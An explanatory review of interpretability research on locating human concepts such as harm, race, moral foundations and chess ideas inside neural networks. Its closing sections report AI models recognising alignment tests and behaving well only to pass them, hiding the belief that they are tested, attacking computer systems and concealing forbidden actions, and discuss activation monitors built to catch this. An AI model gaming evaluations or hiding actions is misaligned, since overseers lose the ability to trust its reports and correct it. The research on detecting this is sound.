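| Pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept | Change one object | Making an act harmful usually changes its wording, tone and seriousness too |
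| Agreed answers after a swap | They follow from the rule | People disagree |

Without these, a researcher can still make the swap but can't say whether it worked.

### An invented test for harm

Here is a made-up example. Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model judges acts using three true-or-false variables: damage, consent (whether the affected person agreed) and intent (whether the act was deliberate). The rule is

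wrong = damage AND (NOT consent) AND intent

The researcher writes two scenarios:

- **Base:** Sam knocked down Leo's shed on purpose. Leo had asked him to.
- **Source:** Priya leaned on Mia's fence on purpose and didn't damage it. Mia had told her not to.

Neither act is wrong under this rule, because Leo consented in the base scenario and the fence was undamaged in the source. Copying the source's lack of consent into the base makes the act damaging, deliberate and against Leo's wishes, so the answer should change to "wrong". Copying the source's verdict instead wouldn't produce that answer, because the source act isn't wrong either.

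If the model does answer "wrong", the site may still hold something other than consent:

| What the site might hold | Why the swap would still work | A source that separates it from consent |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The source contains "not" | Mia did not mind |
| Sentiment | The refusal sounds unfriendly | Mia snapped that Priya should get on with it |
| Severity | A refusal makes an act more serious | A surgeon amputated Mia's leg at her request |

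Mia consents in all three new sources, so copying consent should leave Sam's act acceptable. Copying a negative word, an unpleasant tone or high severity could still make the model answer "wrong". Other explanations, such as that the site might record whether somebody disobeyed an instruction, would need their own pairs.

Easy pairs inflate IIA here too. If all eight combinations of the variables are equally common, copying consent should change the verdict in only one swap in eight, so a site with no effect would still have an IIA of 87.5%.

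### Race in admissions and hiring

Researchers have mostly tested value-laden concepts that have an obvious list of possible values. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that gender bias in word vectors lay in a subspace, which they could project out. Sentiment is similarly convenient to test because a film review is either positive or negative. However, the direction DAS learned for film reviews, discussed in the previous section, had an exaggerated effect.

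Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested the concept of race in two small language models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They gave the models invented applications to 20 universities and for 40 kinds of job. Each application listed a few qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. The models answered yes or no to each application.

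A full causal model would have to specify how Gemma weighs grades against recommendation letters. Nguyen and Tan avoided this by using Gemma itself as the high-level model. To find the expected answer, they put the source's name on the base's application and asked Gemma again. In one of their examples, Scott has good grades and Gemma admits him, but it rejects the same application under the name Deandre. Copying the representation of race from Deandre's run into Scott's should therefore change Gemma's answer from yes to no.

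They used DAS to find a 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. At the last token, IIA was 85% for admissions and 84% for hiring. The admissions score was close to chance in the first layers and only about 54% at layer 5, so the 85% doesn't just reflect easy pairs. LLaMA's best score was lower, and the paper gives it as 72% in one place and 74% in another.

It's less clear that the variable is race. The expected answer reflects everything Gemma associates with a name, such as gender or perhaps social class. The lists also differ in form, since some of the Asian names have two parts, like Li Wei, while the others have one. The subspace could even encode a name's general effect on whether Gemma answers yes or no. Swaps between names from the same group would help test this, because copying race should then change nothing.

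Nguyen and Tan next tried to remove the bias by replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races. These are Gemma's results:

| Task | Bias score | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original | 13.5 | 58% | 50% | 52% | 62% |
| Admissions, race averaged | 5.8 | 60% | 63% | 62% | 58% |
| Hiring, original | 8.6 | 64% | 62% | 62% | 70% |
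| Hiring, race averaged | 5.3 | 66% | 68% | 67% | 66% |

To compute the bias score, Nguyen and Tan take the standard deviation of the decisions on each application under names from all four groups. They then take the mean over applications and multiply by 100, so the score runs from 0 to 50. A score of 13.5 means that the name affected the decision on 27% to 31% of applications. After the averaging intervention, it still affected the decision on 12% to 13% of them.

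Averaging worked better than asking Gemma to be fair. An instruction not to discriminate more than doubled its bias score in hiring, and some other instructions made it reject everyone, which gives a perfect bias score of 0. But averaging was less successful in LLaMA. It lowered the bias score in admissions from 14.2 to 9.6, though LLaMA then favoured White applicants over Asian ones. In hiring, it raised the bias score from 26.8 to 37.8.

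The admissions subspace also transferred poorly to other prompts:

- In hiring, averaging lowered Gemma's bias score from 7.3 to 2.7, but removing random directions lowered it to 4.0.
- When the application was a bulleted list, the score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%.
- When the application stated the applicant's race, the score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the whole activation vector lowered it to 5.1.

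Swaps did no better. On the bulleted lists, the original subspace's IIA was no higher than a random subspace's. Oddly, a subspace found using the lists did reduce bias on ordinary text, with little change in the acceptance rate. Gemma may represent race differently in different prompts, or the original subspace may have encoded something specific to its prompt. Either way, an IIA of 85% on one template is weak evidence of a general concept of race.

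### Three explanations for a pronoun

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* splits a similar problem into causal models that predict different words. For example, a text refers to a technician as "they", mentions a customer who is "she", then returns to the technician and leaves the pronoun blank. A model that binds the pronoun to the technician predicts "they", one that repeats the most recent pronoun predicts "she", and one that follows the stereotype of a technician predicts "he".

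The researchers used Boundless DAS to look for all three mechanisms in six language models. At the best layers, IIA ranged from 60% to 100%, so swaps gave some support to every mechanism in every model. The recency subspace was fairly distinct. In Gemma-2 9B, it scored 99% on the examples designed to isolate recency and 0% on those designed to isolate the stereotype. The subspaces for binding and the stereotype overlapped, perhaps because both mechanisms connect a pronoun to an occupation.

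Using only "he", "she" and "they" limited the test. In each set of examples, two of the three mechanisms predicted the same pronoun for the source, so no single set could distinguish all three.

The researchers then combined the mechanisms in a weighted model, much like the one for entity binding, and report that it explains 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. Like the entity-binding score, this figure is based on comparing probabilities, in this case after whole-state patching, and isn't an IIA. High scores are also easy to get. For OLMo-2 32B, a version of the weighted model with neither recency nor the stereotype still scored 0.98.

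Leaving out binding usually changed the fit very little, and in OLMo-2 13B it improved the fit from 0.953 to 0.975. At Gemma-2 9B's best layer, binding had an IIA of 100%, but leaving it out lowered the fit by only 0.001. A subspace can apparently pass a swap test and still add almost nothing to an explanation of the model's behaviour.

The evidence that the mechanisms compete is stronger. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one attention head that copied the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 held-out examples.

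### Moral foundations

Two studies look for much broader concepts. Both use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, namely care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and (added later) liberty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi et al., 2026) covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) covers three smaller models from the OLMo family.

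| Study | Decoded | Steered | Tested by interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Five foundations | Yes, with effects on questionnaire answers | No |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Six foundations | Preliminary experiments without controls | No |

Yu and colleagues collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for scenarios that merely break a social convention from the average for each foundation's scenarios, which gave one direction per foundation and layer. They then applied these directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored higher on its direction than text about conventions did. At the best layers, the gap was 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

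Yu and colleagues steered each model by adding a multiple of a moral foundation's direction to its activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly linearly with the amount added. Steering from authority toward care also shifted answers on a separate questionnaire about values as predicted 76% of the time. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models shifted as predicted. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because a single question is noisy and training discourages models from describing their politics.

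These results show that the directions can change what a model says about its values, but not that the model uses them to judge a scenario. To test that, a researcher could predict the model's verdict after copying the care component from one scenario into another. But a list of foundations isn't enough to make that prediction, because it doesn't specify how the concerns combine.

The names of the directions also need checking. Yu and colleagues compared the directions with sparse autoencoder features that GPT-5.1 had labelled and people had reviewed. In Llama-3.1 8B, one of the features more confidently linked to "authority" responds to expert-sounding advice, including advice about clutter. A "fairness" feature responds to discussion of the strength of evidence from medical studies. Neither has much to do with obeying leaders or treating people fairly.

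They checked for simpler confounds. Scenarios in each category averaged 12 to 15 words. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, loyalty averaged 0.21 and authority −0.19, so a negative tone can't explain all five directions, though tone could still contribute to some. They also note that they relied on English text and didn't measure side effects of steering, such as changes in what a model refuses to do.

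Reblitz-Richardson used 240 pairs, each with a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. At their best layers, linear probes for all six moral foundations were 100% accurate, but each had only 16 test examples. The directions for the six foundations were also somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The average for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment and tense, was 0.013.

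That comparison depended heavily on the neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson used one shared set of neutral sentences for six non-moral concepts, instead of matching each sentence with its own neutral one, the concepts' average similarity rose to 0.53. With badly chosen pairs, unrelated concepts would have looked more alike than the moral ones.

The matched pairs still don't separate morality from emotional charge. Separating them would require emotional but non-moral sentences with their own neutral matches, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not having run this control. The experiments that removed or added a direction also lack a comparison with random directions, and the largest effects came from unnaturally strong edits.

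A causal model with one variable per foundation might also miss a lot. Reblitz-Richardson wrote dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations accounted for only about 12% of the direction for their dilemma, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Some of the remainder probably comes from the dilemmas' more narrative style.

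### Describing the answers instead of the algorithm

Specifying how a swap should change the answers is less demanding than writing an algorithm that produces them. *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, from November 2026, specifies this change with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should alter their probabilities.

Suppose a multiple-choice question has the options X, C, P and A. The language model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the model's "reading":

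q = (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06)

The simplest rule says that after a swap, the base should have the source's reading. If the source favours its fourth option, the base should now favour its own fourth option, A. A second rule covers concepts that matter only for some questions:

target = g × q(source) + (1 − g) × q(base)

Here g is 1 if the base question depends on the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The method then learns a subspace by gradient descent, as DAS does, but it pairs inputs at random and takes every target from the language model itself.

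With the same data and amount of training, the method performed about as well as DAS on MIB's multiple-choice task. It was more useful on school science questions that Gemma-2 2B got wrong. When the source was one of these questions, swaps reproduced Gemma's own answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Researchers could therefore study a model's judgements about a value-laden concept without first agreeing on which judgements are right.

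The method can also set a reading without a source input. It can even set an equal split between two answers, which might suit concepts that come in degrees. The method produced the requested answer 95% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but only 64% of the time on an arithmetic task where chance was 50%.

However, a looser specification tests less. In the shed example, a researcher could list "wrong" and "not wrong" as the answers and say that the base should take on the source's verdict. A subspace that encodes the final verdict would pass, whatever role consent had played. The swap between the shed and the fence would be uninformative, because both verdicts are "not wrong" and the rule predicts no change. To make it informative, the researcher would have to specify how consent combines with damage and intent, which would mean supplying the causal model after all.

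The paper tests only tasks with small, explicit sets of answers and acknowledges that a suitable list may be hard to write for an abstract variable.

### Approximate pairs

Exact pairs are often impossible to find. No photograph of a dirty kitchen matches one of a clean kitchen in every other way. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) therefore matches images approximately. It covers 46 vision models and concepts such as number and cleanliness, with several types of image for each. For number, the types are handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres.

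To study the change from two to three, they took equal numbers of images of each within one type. A standard algorithm then paired them so as to minimise the total distance between their activation vectors:

Σ ‖ e(k) − e′(π(k)) ‖

Here e(k) is the vector for one image of two, and π pairs that image with an image of three. If the model represents the change as a direction, the differences between paired vectors should all point roughly the same way.

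Within a type, the directions pointed the same way more often than a random baseline in 99.1% of tests, but a direction from one type beat the baseline on another type in only 52.2% of tests. The figure was 99% for the change from dog to horse, 95% for young to old, 47% for two to three, and 18% for dry to wet. So a vision model could have one direction for "one more finger" and another for "one more dot". Harm may have the same problem, because a direction for physical injury may not work for humiliation or fraud.

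The matching does not change the direction. Each image belongs to exactly one pair, so the average of the differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages however the algorithm pairs them. Pairing affects only how consistent the individual differences look. It would matter much more in an interchange test, where each pair has its own predicted answer.

Matching images by the network's own measure of similarity is also risky. If a vision model doesn't distinguish dirt from dim lighting, the matches will be poor for the concept under test. For scenarios about harm, a researcher could instead match on measurements from outside the network, such as length, a sentiment score and people's ratings of severity. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs are approximate. They also didn't intervene on the models, so their results concern how the models represent concepts,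 not whether the models use them.

### When people disagree

Better pairs can't solve the problem of disagreement, because people who disagree about a concept are proposing different high-level models. In the example about the shed, someone else might think that intent is irrelevant:

wrong = damage AND (NOT consent)

The two rules differ only for accidents that cause damage without consent. If all eight combinations are equally common, the rules predict the same answer for seven out of eight swaps. A network that followed the second rule perfectly would therefore have an IIA of 87.5% under the first.

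To tell the two rules apart, the researcher needs to swap consent in scenarios where the damage was accidental. Suppose Leo had said Sam could knock down the shed, and Sam then reversed into it by mistake. If we copy the lack of consent from the fence scenario, the answer is still "not wrong" under the first rule but becomes "wrong" under the second. Keeping only the swaps of consent that should change the answer under the first rule would exclude such cases, because those swaps all involve deliberate damage, where the two rules agree.

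Researchers can test both rules as rival causal models to see which fits the network better. The result could show whose concept of harm is closer to the network's, but not whose concept is right. The network might also follow one rule for property and another for injuries, and then neither person's model would fit every case.

Current studies mostly avoid the cases where people disagree. Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with a single, high-confidence label. This filter makes sense for finding a clear direction, but it excludes the posts that would show how a model handles borderline cases.

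People using the same theory may still get different directions because they choose different examples. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions from the 240 pairs with directions from published scenarios about the same foundations, and the cosine similarity was only 0.07 to 0.21, depending on the foundation. Much of the difference may be noise, since there were only five published scenarios per foundation, but "the fairness direction" clearly depends on the examples used to derive it.

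People who define fairness differently may also disagree about whether an intervention has worked. After Nguyen and Tan averaged out race, Gemma admitted between 58% and 63% of each group, so someone who wants equal acceptance rates might call the result nearly fair. But Nguyen and Tan define fairness as making the same decision for the same qualifications, and Gemma still treated about one application in eight differently depending on the name.

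## From tested tasks to an AI's whole world model

So far, researchers have found variables for fairly simple things, such as whether two objects match or whether a subject is singular. Someone who wants an AI to protect people's health needs to find the concept of health in its world model, which is everything the AI represents about what exists and how things affect each other. Getting from the test results to that hope depends on four claims:

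1. Trained networks contain variables that correspond to human concepts.
2. Researchers can locate those variables.
3. The AI uses the same variable wherever the concept matters, including outside the task that researchers tested.
4. These claims will still hold for more capable AI systems.

All four have to be true of the same concept. Suppose researchers find a variable for health by asking a language model medical questions. If the model uses a different variable when it plans a hospital's budget, changing the first one won't change the plan.

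### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known reason to expect human concepts in an AI is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
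- **Convergence:** many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. If X and Y are the details of two distant systems and S is the summary, then

P(X, Y | S) = P(X | S) × P(Y | S)

In other words, once you know S, the remaining details of X tell you nothing more about Y.

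If the hypothesis is true, an AI will learn many of the concepts people care about because they are useful for predicting the world. The AI might not care about the same things, but it would at least have concepts that researchers could refer to. Wentworth presents this as an empirical claim and proposes training a network in a simulated world with known abstractions, then looking for those abstractions inside the network. The Othello experiments come close to this test, because the network learned to represent the board, which summarises everything about the past moves that affects which moves will be legal.

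But Othello's rules define the board exactly, whereas many human concepts are less precise. One commenter on Wentworth's post accepts that some abstractions are useful but doubts that every mind will find the same ones. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and an AI might similarly have concepts that we lack. Another commenter expects the hypothesis to work better for "trees" than for "justice", because our concept of justice probably depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

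Wentworth replies that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so no two are arbitrarily close together. A rough indication is then enough to pick one out, which would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. This is plausible for "snow" but less reassuring for "fairness", because people who have heard that word all their lives still disagree about what it covers.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. The claim could be true even if the description is wrong, so finding the same concept in several networks would support the claim without confirming the description.

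### Similar representations in different models

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists a related idea alongside Wentworth's work, the Platonic representation hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues. They argue that different models' representations are becoming more alike, and report that as vision and language models get larger, their representations match more closely in which inputs count as similar.

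However, two models can both represent a dog as more like a wolf than a car and still use that information differently. Comparing similarities doesn't show whether swapping a variable would have the same effect in both models. Even the 22 language models in the binding experiments, which all used the same three signals, weighted them very differently.

Most of these models also learn from text and photographs that people produced. Learning the concepts that English speakers use helps a model predict English captions, whether or not those concepts are natural. This makes human concepts easier to find in today's language models, but finding them there is weak evidence about what an AI would learn without human data.

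### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, is a better test because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in its network. They wrote 116 concepts as small programs, such as one that checks whether a player has both bishops, and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They trained linear probes for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, typically using 100,000 positions from human games.

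The probes recovered many of the concepts at least partly, and did much better than probes on the raw input or an untrained network. For many concepts, they recovered little before about 32,000 training steps. Later in training, accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off by about layer 10 of 20.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's assessment of a position from the difference between the two players' numbers of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the weights for the pieces, averaged across three training runs, were close to the values that people normally give them. This is good evidence for convergence, since AlphaZero could not have copied those values from people.

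The resemblance has limits. Stockfish's measure of threats at first became easier to read from AlphaZero's network, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. McGrath and colleagues used an unsupervised method to look for other patterns in the activations, and most of those they found in the later layers remain unexplained.

Training runs also differed in their preferred moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many players consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of AlphaZero's four training runs gave one reply a probability of 89% to 93%, while the other two gave the alternative 86% to 89%. The networks may have had the same concepts and weighed them differently, but finding a concept in one network doesn't show how another will use it.

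McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes show correlation, not causation. The distinction matters because, in most of the chess networks Balogh and Jelasity tested, the decoded board seemed to have no causal role in the last layer.

### Looking for concepts without names

Most tasks in causal abstraction research have an algorithm that people already know. This makes the tests possible, but it probably makes human-like variables look more common than they are. Even in two-digit addition, researchers couldn't find a variable for the carried digit in the familiar algorithm. They could only try other causal models that somebody had thought of.

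Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts without starting from a human list. Their method works as follows:

1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagree about the best move.
2. Compare the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search prefers with weaker sequences that it rejects.
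3. Find a direction in the activations, v, that separates them.
4. Find other positions where v also separates the preferred sequence from a rejected one, and use some of these examples to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picks the right move in them. Test it on the rest.
5. Keep v only if activations from AlphaZero's games can reconstruct it better than activations from human games can.

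For a concept that the preferred sequence increases, the third step is

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected sequences. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so minimising it favours directions that use few neurons. The inequality is reversed for a concept that AlphaZero avoids.

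The teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than two in every hundred survived.

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

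| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters' scores rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, so studying the solutions may simply have taught the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level.

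The concepts are hard to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first moved further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice possible. The plan in another puzzle for the same concept involved an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

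It's also unclear whether people lacked these concepts. The novelty test compares games, and a player may understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

The teaching experiment also doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the directions. The grandmasters and the earlier version of AlphaZero learned from examples of good moves, and the researchers used the directions only to select those examples. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the project, does report a causal test of some directions. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along directions for known strategic themes, it solved more puzzles on those themes. The paper reports no such test for the new concepts.

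For language models, researchers can now get hypotheses in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply a list of concepts. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

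The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so researchers have to check their faithfulness in other ways. Interchange interventions could help. For example, if a description mentions a belief about being tested, a researcher could make that belief a variable in a causal model and predict what should happen when it changes. A concept like the one in the chess puzzles would be harder to check because the researcher may not know what to predict.

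### Whether one variable serves many tasks

The best evidence that a located variable can have a general role comes from Llama, which uses largely the same neurons for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Similarly, a direction that distinguishes singular from plural in one language often works in another.

The race subspace in Gemma is a good counterexample, because it transferred poorly from one kind of university application to other prompts.

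People may also use different concepts for different tasks. A third commenter on Wentworth's post gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a reference island and track its position against the stars during a voyage. Some anthropologists, who were used to maps, mistook the island for an emergency stopping place, although it is sometimes imaginary. A navigator and a map reader can both know where they are without using the same variable to represent it. An AI could likewise use different concepts of health for different purposes.

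Researchers could test whether an AI has a general concept by learning a subspace on one task and swapping its values in many other tasks without retraining. If the swaps failed, the AI might still have the concept, because the search might have found a narrower variable that happened to work on the first task. But success on a wide range of tasks would be much better evidence of a general concept than a higher IIA on the original task.

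The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer, shows how demanding this test would have to be. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that described the problem in 2021, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that the diamond still appears to be there.

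The AI could have one variable for whether the diamond is there and another for whether people would think it is. If researchers use only cases where the cameras are accurate, both variables have the same value, so a test can't tell them apart. Researchers could also stage thefts with fake footage, where the two values would differ. But they could stage only tricks they had thought of, and the variable they found might not track whether the diamond is there when the trick is new.

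A successful test would therefore have to find a variable that stays accurate when people are fooled in unfamiliar ways. A high score on cases that people can check isn't enough, especially if the alignment map can fit almost anything.

### Whether more capable systems will be harder to understand

There is some reason for optimism about larger models. Edits to binding labels became more effective as models grew, and the experiments on characters' beliefs included a model with 405 billion parameters.

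Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, but no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

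If this holds for language models, researchers will find it easier to locate variables and propose causal models. But understanding neurons on ordinary inputs may not be enough. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, points out that one of the original reasons for studying networks was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations.

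AlphaZero suggests that an AI can also replace a human concept with one better suited to its task. Many human concepts remained readable in its network even when it was far stronger than any person, but the fit to Stockfish's threats was poorer. Such a replacement would be a serious problem for a value-laden concept, because people might want the AI to keep the human version even if another one predicted the world better.

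### What interpretability teams are working on

Some of the largest interpretability teams now focus less on explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measures progress by experiment.

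Nanda, Engels and colleagues give an example from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests showed the rate of misaligned behaviour falling to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate fell because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how Sonnet makes decisions to discover that the 0% was misleading, although the subtraction only partly solved the problem.

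A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

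One reason is that people can learn less from what models write down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what led to those decisions.

Written reasoning may become less informative, so Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

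This work doesn't require researchers to find every human concept in an AI's world model. A monitor might need to detect only whether the AI is hiding something or thinks it is being tested. But the monitor has to work in situations its designers didn't anticipate, so it matters whether the AI uses the same variable there as in the tested tasks.
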